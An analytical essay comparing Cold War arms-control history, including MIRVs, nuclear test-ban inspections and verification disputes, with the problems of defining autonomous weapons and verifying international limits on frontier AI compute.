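The best-known failure of foresight in arms control concerns multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which are warheads carried on a single missile but each aimed at a different target. The United States began deploying them in 1970, during the SALT talks. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive weapons. The interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry.

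A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the omission mattered. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker who fires 500 missiles destroys about 400 and is left with 500 against 600, so striking first has made it worse off. If every missile has three warheads, 667 missiles can aim two warheads at each silo and destroy 96 per cent of them. The attacker then has 333 missiles left and the victim has 40. In a crisis, each side would have a reason to fire first, even though neither had added a launcher. The real temptation was much weaker, because both sides also had submarines and bombers, which an attack on silos would not have destroyed.

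The United States led in MIRVs in 1972, but not for long. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1973 and then put them on missiles that were bigger than most American ones and could carry more warheads. Some of these missiles went into silos that Kissinger had agreed in Moscow to let the Soviets enlarge. In December 1974 he told reporters he wished he had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

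Others in Washington had seen the danger in time. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution, prompted largely by MIRVs, that urged Nixon to propose a mutual halt to new strategic deployments. Both governments proposed MIRV bans that year, but each on terms that suited itself. The American proposal required inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviet proposal allowed testing, so Moscow could have caught up while the Americans stopped deploying.

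Kissinger may therefore have failed to foresee the consequences, or he may have heard the warnings and not known whether to believe them. He may also have understood the consequences and preferred to keep the American lead. His later regret does not show which explanation is right, since a statesman has some reason to describe a choice that turned out badly as an oversight.

### How arms-control theory reached Moscow

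Experts have the most influence on negotiations when many of them make the same argument. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts whose shared understanding of a problem influences policy. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler (1992) applied the term to the American scientists, economists and strategists who worked out the theory of nuclear arms control around 1960. He used a definition in which members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging what counts as knowledge, and a policy they want governments to adopt.

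They argued that defending cities against missiles could make war more likely. If one country could shoot down most of the missiles fired in retaliation, its rival would fear a first strike and might build more missiles or fire first. According to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes, most senior American officers found such ideas "odd", because the theories seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps leave its own cities undefended.

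In Adler's account, the American government adopted the theory as its basis for negotiation, and the idea then spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the ABM Treaty. One route was the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and let scientists from both blocs talk privately. At the Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India, early in 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. A smaller Soviet-American study group, known as the Doty group, met for ten years from 1965.

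The Soviet Union may have been persuaded to limit missile defences, but if so, it took years. In November 1964 it paraded what looked like a missile-defence interceptor. When Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, argued for such limits at a summit in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, reacted indignantly. In 1972 Kosygin's government signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

Moscow also had reasons to sign that did not require it to accept the theory. Adler lists several, including the American lead in technology, the arrival of MIRVs, the wish to lock in equality with the United States and the hope of saving money. He dates the first changes in Soviet military doctrine to 1964 and 1965. These changes came soon after the Udaipur meeting, but also soon after the Cuban missile crisis, which could have changed Soviet thinking without help from American theorists. Adler's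 account would be stronger with evidence that Soviet officials who had met the Americans changed their minds before colleagues who had the same interests but had not met them.

Some researchers want a similar community for AI. Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that diplomats are unprepared for the problems that frontier models will bring to warfare, so AI researchers must take a leading role. They acknowledge that methods for examining the inside of a neural network do not yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept. AI experts therefore do not fully share the standards of knowledge that Adler's definition requires. They may not need complete agreement, since Adler describes the American arms controllers as several factions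 that combined against common opponents.

### What senators heard about AI

Legislators help decide which experts the public hears, and in many countries they must approve treaties. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach (2026) looked for assumptions that technology companies promoted and senators took up. She analysed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight, held in 2023 and 2024 by a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. She marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes.

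Leach found that witnesses and senators assumed that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that American companies were building it in line with American values, in contrast to China. She also found that qualifications tended to disappear when claims were repeated. Sam Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned both among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the caveat.

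The assumption that AI is unstoppable matters most for an international agreement. An official who holds it may never consider joint restraint, just as Nicholson left that option out of his memorandum on the railways to Seistan. When Blumenthal said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen," he may have been expressing this assumption, or he may only have been making a political forecast. The forecast would be reasonable, since companies able to stop may still choose not to.

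The evidence that senators got these ideas from industry is weak. In one of Leach's examples, William Dally, of the chip company Nvidia, and Senator Cory Booker both said the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Leach also gives examples but does not count how often senators accepted or rejected each idea. She writes that ten of the sixteen participants represented industry, but also that 21 people testified, which would make those ten a minority. The witnesses included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who had signed an open letter calling for a pause.

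Leach describes AI models as machines that copy and predict without learning or knowing anything, and she agrees with critics who say the technology will never live up to the hype. On those assumptions, a senator who expects great things from AI has been misled, but progress since the hearings counts against them. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved just over half of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that each require working out an unfamiliar rule, which is hard to describe as copying. Her observation about lost caveats does not depend on her view of the technology, because a senator who drops a witness's qualification has misreported the evidence even if the prediction later comes true.

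Leach studied senators' statements but did not test their knowledge. Huang (2024), in *Can you change your mind?*, says policymakers often have limited technical expertise but does not measure it. Friedman's survey tested officials on world affairs rather than technology. A similar survey on AI could include questions with definite answers for legislators and diplomats, such as whether a cap on training compute would restrict an already trained model (it would not). Asking respondents how sure they are of their answers could distinguish those who know they need advice from those who are confident and wrong.

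### Defining an autonomous weapon

Negotiators draft treaty language from what they know, so gaps in their knowledge can end up in the text. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that covers different kinds of weapon in separate protocols. Most of the work is done by a Group of Governmental Experts, which needs consensus, so a single state can block a text. The group has spent much of its time trying to define an autonomous weapon.

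The most common definition of an autonomous weapon comes from a 2012 American defence directive, according to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*. It covers weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further intervention by a human operator. In September 2025 a few delegations insisted on adding the word "identify", but it soon became clear that they did not all mean the same thing by it, according to Varella (2025) in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Laura Varella works for Reaching Critical Will, which campaigns for a ban.

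A drone might carry a description of a certain tank, search an area and attack whatever matches. Some delegations would have said that the drone identifies its target, because it recognises the tank. Others seemed to think that a weapon identifies targets only if it develops the description itself. On that reading, the drone and many other weapons that find and attack targets on their own would fall outside the definition. Two governments could therefore have signed the same sentence believing that it covered very different weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out what the second reading would exclude and offered wording to explain the term.

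The argument over the word "lethal" has less to do with knowledge. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and several others want to keep it because the group's mandate uses it. Many other states want to drop it because the laws of war do not classify weapons by whether they kill, and an autonomous weapon can also injure people or destroy a bridge. Varella suspects that some governments are prolonging the debate to prevent negotiations or to get a very narrow definition. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that in March 2026 the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Both sides probably understood the difference between those phrases.

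On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS agreed to describe an autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that, operating together, can identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes death, without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this leaves important questions open. The GGE's December draft, *Rolling Text* (2025), required the parts to be "functionally integrated". That would have excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The agreed phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and a third unit may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Sari thinks governments may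 not always be able to say in advance which combination counts as the weapon.

Before the group adopted the text, its chairman said that a system should be judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. An automatic United Nations transcript also records Turkey's view that the description creates no new obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty. The ICRC (2026) had called the draft description "workable and principled" and asked governments not to narrow it. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that an earlier draft would not have covered software that recommends targets for people to approve, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. An army could therefore stay outside the definition by leaving the final step to a human.

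The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. 日本時事新聞's article *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) compares what governments proposed with what they decided.

| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
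| Proposal by Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Decision | An instrument whose legal status remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The experts will recommend in their 2028 report whether the instrument should be binding. The conference settled on "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate", as its president explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Three weeks earlier, a UN General Assembly committee, which does not need consensus, had voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

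Better technical knowledge could settle what "identify" means, but it would not make the United States or Russia want a binding treaty. The American working paper argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians. Evidence could test the claim about civilians. The paper also argued that governments can revise a non-binding document more easily as technology changes. This is a fair point about the limits of foresight, but it also suits a country that does not want to be bound.

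### Limits set by training compute

Many proposals for limiting frontier AI would set a numerical ceiling on training compute, which looks easier to agree on than a word like "identify". A common estimate of training compute for current language models multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from, and then by six. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to process the text and four to work out how to adjust the model. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

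Compute is attractive to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because large training runs need chips and electricity that are hard to hide. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk.

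A ceiling of 10²⁶ operations can miss very capable models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion of its parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one thirtieth of the ceiling. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Many companies do not publish such figures, so officials often have to rely on outside estimates and may misjudge which models exceed a ceiling.

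Even a well-chosen compute ceiling would go out of date. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by 80% each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations when governments sign an agreement would take 2 × 10²⁵ after one year and 4 × 10²⁴ after two. To restrict the same ability, governments would have to lower the ceiling to one twenty-fifth of its original level within two years. The CCW gave its experts the same amount of time to draft a text.

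A compute limit could still help. Developers also need computing power for research experiments, so a limit on the total number of chips could slow development even if individual models stayed under a ceiling on training compute. The parties could also agree in advance to review that ceiling every six months. This would make it easier to keep up with better algorithms, but each review would give governments another chance to refuse to change it.

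A treaty could instead limit what models can do, but their abilities can also change faster than its terms. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, at least two people had solved each puzzle, while the best models scored below 5 per cent. A diplomat might have proposed 50 per cent that month as a safely distant limit, but GPT-5.2 passed that score within nine months.

Scores also depend on the testing conditions. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 per cent on the previous edition of the puzzles within the usual computing limit, and 87.5 per cent with about 170 times as much computing. A treaty that banned models scoring above 80 per cent would therefore have allowed or forbidden this one depending on the set-up, and negotiators who did not know this might not have thought to specify the set-up. A treaty would need tests of how dangerous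 a model is, which the puzzles do not measure, but negotiators would still have to decide who runs those tests and how.

Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2023 article by Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison that contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons developed over decades, while AI may change substantially during a single negotiation. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies lead in AI, so officials have to ask those companies what is coming.

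### Experts with interests of their own

Companies that would have to obey a treaty are poor judges of how strict it should be. An executive may exaggerate what AI will do because that attracts investors, or play down a risk to avoid regulation. A company's figures for training compute may be the best available, but they come from a developer whose models a compute limit might restrict.

Independent scientists can be one-sided too. Adler cites two complaints about them from the American debate on missile defence in the 1960s. The strategist Herman Kahn said that about 90 per cent of the scientists who spoke publicly or advised the government part-time on defence opposed missile defence. Paul Nitze, another leading strategist, called an article by the presidential science advisers Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York "an example of dirty pool". If members of an epistemic community share an error,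 consulting more of them will not correct it.

Yet an expert's interest in the outcome is a reason to check a claim rather than dismiss it. Kahn's 90 per cent might reflect fashion or shared politics, or most people who understood the radars and interceptors may have doubted they would work. Experts on opposing sides can often test each other's claims about the technology, and governments sometimes set up joint technical working groups for them to do so. Michael Brenner, whom Adler quotes, found that scientists testifying to Congress on missile defence carefully separated questions that science could answer from those that required a subjective estimate. Legislators could then defer to the scientists on radar performance and make up their own minds about Soviet intentions.

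An official who refused to listen to experts would still bring his own biases to the decision, and he would have less information, as Kissinger did in Moscow.

Cross-examination works less well for forecasts, because nobody can yet check what AI will be able to do in five years. Officials can still learn whose forecasts deserve attention by asking experts for probabilities on nearer events and scoring the answers. Suppose that in March 2025 one expert gave an 80 per cent chance that a model would pass 50 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark by the end of the year, and another gave a 10 per cent chance. GPT-5.2 passed that mark in December, so their Brier scores, where lower is better, would have been 0.04 and 0.81. One good score could be luck, but after several dozen questions an official would have some basis for preferring one expert to the other, without needing to understand how the models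 work.

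## Verification and the evidence of cheating

Governments that sign an agreement have to find out whether the other side is keeping it. Monitoring means collecting evidence, for instance by photographing missile bases from space. Verification also includes judging what the evidence means. Better instruments improve monitoring, but two officials looking at the same photograph may still disagree about whether anyone has cheated.

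### From a signal to an accusation

Verifying an agreement involves several stages, as Allan Krass (1985) explained in *Verification*, and political judgement counts for more at each successive one. Instruments record something, technicians turn the recording into usable data, and analysts decide whether the data suggest a violation. Leaders then decide how much the apparent violation matters and how to respond.

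Even analysts may be unsure whether a country has cheated. The SALT II treaty of 1979 barred both superpowers from changing the throw-weight of an existing missile, roughly the load it can carry, by more than 5 per cent. Krass supposes that monitors could detect such a change with only about 50 per cent confidence. A suspicious reading might then mean either that the Soviets had broken the treaty or that the instruments were slightly inaccurate.

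False alarms also make verification harder. More sensitive instruments catch more violations but also react to more innocent events. Engineers can estimate how many false alarms and missed violations to expect, but policymakers have to decide which would be worse.

### One alarm and two observers

Suppose an alarm catches 90 per cent of violations and also sounds 10 per cent of the time when nobody has cheated. Before it sounds, one official puts the chance that the rival is cheating at 5 per cent, and another puts it at 40 per cent. When the alarm sounds, Bayes' rule raises the first official's probability of cheating to (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), or 32 per cent. The same calculation raises the second official's to 86 per cent.

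| | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion beforehand | 5% | 40% |
| After an alarm | 32% | 86% |
| After no alarm | 0.6% | 7% |

The two officials agree on how reliable the alarm is, and each has correctly multiplied the odds of cheating by nine. But the first still thinks the rival is probably honest, while the second is almost ready to accuse it. A second, independent alarm would bring their estimates of the probability of cheating closer together, to 81 and 98 per cent. Two alarms from the same instrument may share a fault, however, in which case the second adds little evidence.

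Bias would widen the gap. The second official might assume that innocent events almost never set off the alarm when this rival is involved. If he puts the false-alarm rate at 2 per cent, an alarm raises his suspicion to 97 per cent. Or he might take alarms seriously but ignore the quiet periods, which ought to cut his suspicion to 7 per cent. He would then eventually become certain that even an honest rival is cheating, because an honest rival still sets off a false alarm now and then.

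In SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, Krass gives examples of Americans treating a lack of evidence as grounds for suspicion. Amrom Katz, a critic of the SALT treaties, wrote that "we have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". This is true of every country, whether or not it is hiding anything. According to a study that Krass cites, during the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s John F. Kennedy and General Maxwell Taylor took the lack of evidence of a large Soviet missile deployment as a sign that one was imminent. Misplaced trust can be just as resistant to evidence. In 1941 Stalin was so sure that Hitler would keep their non-aggression pact that he ignored the preparations for an invasion.

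One version of Katz's worry is sensible. If a careful cheater would set off the alarm only 20 per cent of the time, a quiet period should lower the second official's suspicion slightly, from 40 to 37 per cent. He can reasonably stay suspicious of a rival that is good at hiding things, but a quiet period should never make him more suspicious.

Sometimes the evidence fits honesty and cheating almost equally well. Krass describes a scheme for counting mobile missiles in which each side moves an agreed number among many shelters and opens a random sample to the other's satellites. Suppose a country is allowed 200 missiles in 4,000 shelters and opens 400 of them. The satellites should see about 20 missiles if the country is honest and about 25 if it is hiding 50 extra, but chance alone will often shift the count by four or so. If they see 22, an official who trusts the country and one who suspects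 it can each say that the count is what he expected.

Close monitoring may also fail to build trust. In an experiment that Krass reports, students supervised two workers who produced the same amount, but could watch only one of them closely. When the students then had to choose which worker needed more watching, almost all of them treated the one they had barely watched as more trustworthy. They had some reason to, since the other might have worked only because of the supervision. A government that finds no violations under heavy inspection may likewise suspect that its rival complied only because of the inspections.

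### How much verification is enough

American administrations from Nixon to Carter asked for "adequate" verification, meaning that the United States had to be able to detect "any Soviet cheating which would pose a significant military risk" in time to respond. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told the Senate that small-scale cheating might go unnoticed but would hardly be worth the political risk, while the United States would detect large-scale cheating in time.

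Many Americans wanted more than this. Some thought that every violation mattered, however small, because it showed whether the Soviets could be trusted and tested whether Washington would object. Others assumed that Moscow was cheating and wanted proof that it was not. Krass points out that no monitoring system can supply such proof, because a violation could always have gone undetected. One senator complained to Brown that his wife would be suspicious if he came home and said he had been "adequately faithful". By the early 1980s the Reagan administration had replaced "adequate" with "effective", a stricter standard that it never fully defined.

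Krass argues that technical analysis cannot determine which of these standards is right. Seismologists can calculate the chance that a network of instruments will detect an underground explosion of a given size, but not whether a 30 per cent chance of exposure is enough to deter cheating, as some analysts believe, or whether a government should insist on 90 per cent. That depends on how hostile the two sides are and what each thinks the other would gain by cheating.

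Brown's best example is a 1984 proposal to stop producing nuclear explosives. Under the proposal, monitoring would be adequate if it could probably detect secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years, or one per cent a year. That tenth would have been enough for at least 1,000 warheads. He remarked that a president who called this adequate would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*. The political risk was large, even though the military risk was arguably small because a state would also have to build the warheads and missiles in secret.

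Governments also use verification as an excuse. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation to the first SALT talks, wrote that Nixon told it to "raise the flag of on-site inspection" if the Soviets proposed a ban on multiple warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known Moscow would almost certainly refuse inspections. If so, the American demand for inspections in 1970 is poor evidence of how much the United States feared cheating.

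Technical facts can still narrow the argument. They did so in the negotiations over a nuclear test ban, although they first made it worse.

### The experts' report and the new data

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Explosions in the atmosphere scatter radioactive debris that other countries can collect. Underground explosions are harder to identify because they can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. In August the scientists agreed that a worldwide network of about 180 control posts could detect explosions down to about five kilotons, the force of 5,000 tons of TNT. Inspectors would visit the sites of tremors that the network could not identify.

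This agreement rested on weak evidence. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that the experts extrapolated their conclusions about underground explosions from a single test. For high-altitude explosions, where they had no test, the same experts declined to recommend a system. The diplomats who began negotiating that October nonetheless treated the experts' report as settled.

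The United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada that month. On 5 January 1959 its negotiator, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, that the tests had shown the best method of telling explosions from earthquakes worked less well than the experts had thought. There were also about twice as many earthquakes equivalent to an explosion of a given size as the experts had thought. The planned network could therefore identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, unless the two sides agreed to more posts and inspections.

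Tsarapkin refused to discuss the data. He said that negotiations needed a fixed basis, and accused the Americans of looking for a reason to send ten times as many inspection teams. Wadsworth later wrote that the talks never completely recovered from the news.

Jacobson and Stein give an innocent explanation for the way the Americans presented the data. President Eisenhower's first reaction was that the government had to tell the truth, and opponents of a test ban would have leaked the findings anyway. Some in the State Department also doubted that the government could agree on a reasonable proposal to accompany the findings. But Tsarapkin could not see any of this. Both an honest government and one that wanted to wreck the talks would have reported the findings, so the announcement should have done little to change his opinion of American motives. His refusal should likewise have done little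 to change the American opinion of his motives, since it could have come from a wish to test in secret or from a fear of spies.

The fear of spies was reasonable. In 1955 Eisenhower had proposed "Open Skies", under which each superpower could photograph the other from the air. Krass thinks the proposal was partly a sincere attempt to reduce the fear of surprise attack. But at the time the American air force had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces and lacked accurate information about where those forces were, which the photographs would have supplied.

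### Bargaining over a number

Since no network could identify the cause of every tremor, the two sides began to bargain over a fixed number of inspections a year. The Soviet Union offered three in 1960. By 1961 the United States was asking for between 12 and 20, or one for every five unexplained tremors. On 28 November 1961, the Soviet Union withdrew its offer and said that each country's own instruments were enough.

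In 1962 new research helped the negotiators. American scientists had expected 60 to 100 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union above the size that the proposed treaty covered, but now expected only 10 to 15. By the new estimate, Washington had been asking for about as many inspections as there were tremors to inspect. It responded by proposing a treaty that covered tremors of every size, of which it expected 50 to 75 a year to remain unexplained, and said it would need fewer inspections than before.

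On 19 December 1962, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy and offered two or three inspections a year. Khrushchev said the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, on 30 October that two to four would be enough. The letter delighted Kennedy, but the number puzzled him. In his reply of 28 December, published as *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963), he wrote that there "appears to have been some misunderstanding". Dean had told him that the only number Dean had mentioned was between eight and ten.

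Each leader believed he had already made the important concession. Khrushchev had accepted inspections again after rejecting them for a year. Kennedy had come down from a range of 12 to 20 inspections and had hoped the Soviets would make an equivalent move.

### What Dean and Wiesner said

Dean gave his version in a letter of February 1963, after Kuznetsov had apparently told the disarmament conference in Geneva that Dean was willing to accept three inspections. According to Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Kuznetsov asked him in late October whether the United States could accept two or three, and he replied "emphatically no". When they met again on 7 November, Kuznetsov reminded Dean that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number. Dean explained that by small he meant nearer eight to ten, and Kuznetsov answered that the Soviet Union would never agree to that.

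If this is accurate, the Soviet deputy foreign minister knew the American figure six weeks before Khrushchev sent his letter. But Dean had an obvious interest in clearing himself. He names a State Department colleague who was with him in November, but no one who was present at the October conversation, the one Khrushchev cited. The American accounts also differ on a detail. Jacobson and Stein say that Kuznetsov read out a draft of Khrushchev's letter at the October meeting, while Dean describes him reading a memorandum from Khrushchev in November.

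Khrushchev may have been relying on other Americans. In late October Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, met the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Fedorov in Washington. Wiesner told him he was confident that the United States could reduce its demand if Moscow again accepted a small number of inspections. According to Jacobson and Stein, Wiesner wanted to restart the talks and did not mean to suggest that three or four inspections would be enough. In September, at a London meeting of the Pugwash conferences, which had helped to spread the theory of arms control, some American scientists had also said privately that the West would be satisfied with very few inspections. Their remarks may have given a false impression of American policy.

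Most of the Soviet account comes through Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who visited Khrushchev on behalf of the Vatican. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk* and Cousins, a Soviet contact named Zhukov told Cousins that Wiesner had said two or three inspections would be enough, and that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy refused. This is weak evidence of what Wiesner said, because the claim had passed through two people before Rusk wrote it down. Zhukov's claim does match Khrushchev's own statement to Cousins that he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to offer three inspections on the understanding that the Americans would accept.

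A real misunderstanding seems likely. The United States had been asking for as many as 20 inspections, so eight was a small number by its standards, while the Soviet Union had once offered three and would naturally take "small" to mean about that many. But Khrushchev also had a motive to say he had been misled. He faced opposition to his policy at home and from China, and a broken American promise would have been easier to explain than his own misjudgement.

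### Whether the misunderstanding cost a treaty

The gap narrowed in the following months. The Americans came down to seven inspections a year, and in April 1963 reporters heard of a British and American offer, which they believed was for 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year (Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*). Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, also offered to send senior envoys to Moscow (U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*).

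The next table estimates how useful the disputed inspections would be for detecting secret tests. It assumes that 60 tremors a year remain unexplained, that six of them are secret tests (an invented number), and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test.

| Inspections a year | Who proposed the number | Chance of catching at least one of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Soviet Union, December 1962 | 28% |
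| 4 | Britain and the United States, April 1963 (reported, rounded down) | 35% |
| 7 | United States, early 1963 | 54% |
| 10 | United States, late 1962 (upper figure) | 68% |
| 20 | United States, 1961 (upper figure) | 92% |

On these assumptions, the Soviet offer roughly meets the 30 per cent standard that Krass mentions, and the old American demand meets the 90 per cent one. If there were only one secret test to catch, the chances would fall to 5 per cent with three inspections and 33 per cent with 20. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, or worse if a test left little to find on the surface. The calculation gives the chance of detection for each number of inspections, but someone still has to judge whether six secret tests a year would matter.

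The two sides disagreed about more than the number of inspections. The Americans wanted to settle how large an area inspectors could search, who would be on the teams and how to choose which tremors to inspect. The Soviets wanted to agree on two or three inspections first and thought the Americans were stalling. In July 1963 Khrushchev told Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would no longer accept even one inspection (U.S. State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*). On 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that required no inspections. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but underground testing continued.

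This looks like a missed opportunity in Larson's sense, at least for the two leaders. Jacobson and Stein think that both were willing to go further than many of their colleagues. But important groups in Moscow did not want to give up more secrecy. In Washington, some feared secret Soviet tests, and some of the same people wanted to continue American ones. The Senate approved the partial ban by 80 votes to 19, and 15 switched votes would have defeated it. A full ban that relied on three inspections a year would have been harder to pass. The misunderstanding damaged Khrushchev's trust and weakened his standing at home, but even without it the treaty would have needed approval from people who did not want one.

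### Yellow rain and anthrax

Accusations of cheating have also gone wrong in both directions. In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, said the United States had physical evidence that fungal toxins were being used as weapons in South-East Asia. Washington blamed the Soviet Union and its allies. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill, and an American laboratory had found toxins in a few samples.

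The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and others then found that the spots in samples of "yellow rain" were mostly pollen. They argued that the spots were droppings from wild honeybees, which defecate in large numbers as they fly. Other laboratories, including some run by governments, mostly failed to find the toxins. The United States never withdrew the charge, and a few researchers still defend it, but bee droppings are the best explanation for the yellow spots.

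The American government had treated a handful of positive samples as reliable evidence before anyone knew the test's false-positive rate. Officials who already suspected Moscow needed little more evidence. After a false alarm, officials' suspicion rarely falls all the way back to its earlier level. Krass wrote in 1985 that even conclusive proof that yellow rain was natural would not undo all the harm the accusation had done.

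During the same years the Soviet Union really was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty, which came into force in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet government signed it and then expanded its germ weapons programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

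In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts suspected the plant, but Meselson, who was later right about yellow rain, thought the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible. Meselson led a team to the city, mapped where the victims had been, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

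Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from people who had worked in it, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik, a laboratory director who defected to Britain in 1989. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior manager at Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States also had a secret programme until he toured American sites in 1991. The United States had ended its programme in 1969.

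Proof of one violation is a good reason to think another more likely. But the yellow spots were pollen, and an official who learned about Biopreparat would still have had to judge them on the evidence about the spots themselves.

### What inspectors of an AI agreement would look for

Many proposals for an international limit on frontier AI would cap training compute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement with such a cap, modelled on a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues. That proposal would enforce the cap by tracking AI chips and checking what they are used for. Researchers have suggested several ways to track and check the chips, but each has gaps.

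| What inspectors would watch | How they could do it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records, serial numbers, physical counts | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before the records began |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Small or scattered sites, and secret work at a site with an ordinary use |
| Training runs | Usage records from the chips, repeating part of a run to check it | False records, runs split between sites, and better algorithms that need less computing |

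A chip count can be very accurate and still miss enough chips to train a large model. Suppose a country has 10 million AI chips and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them. If each of the missing 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they could together perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, three times the threshold in the American executive order of 2023. Training a model on the scale of DeepSeek's V3, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would require only about 1,000 of these chips for the same period, or one in 10,000 of the country's stock.

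The accuracy required of the count therefore depends on the cap. Wiesner argued similarly in 1961 that nuclear inspections would have to become stricter as arsenals shrank, because a few hidden weapons would matter more. Krass objected that Wiesner assumed distrust would stay the same, when successful disarmament would probably reduce it. Successful limits on AI may also reduce distrust, but governments would have to choose the first cap before that could happen.

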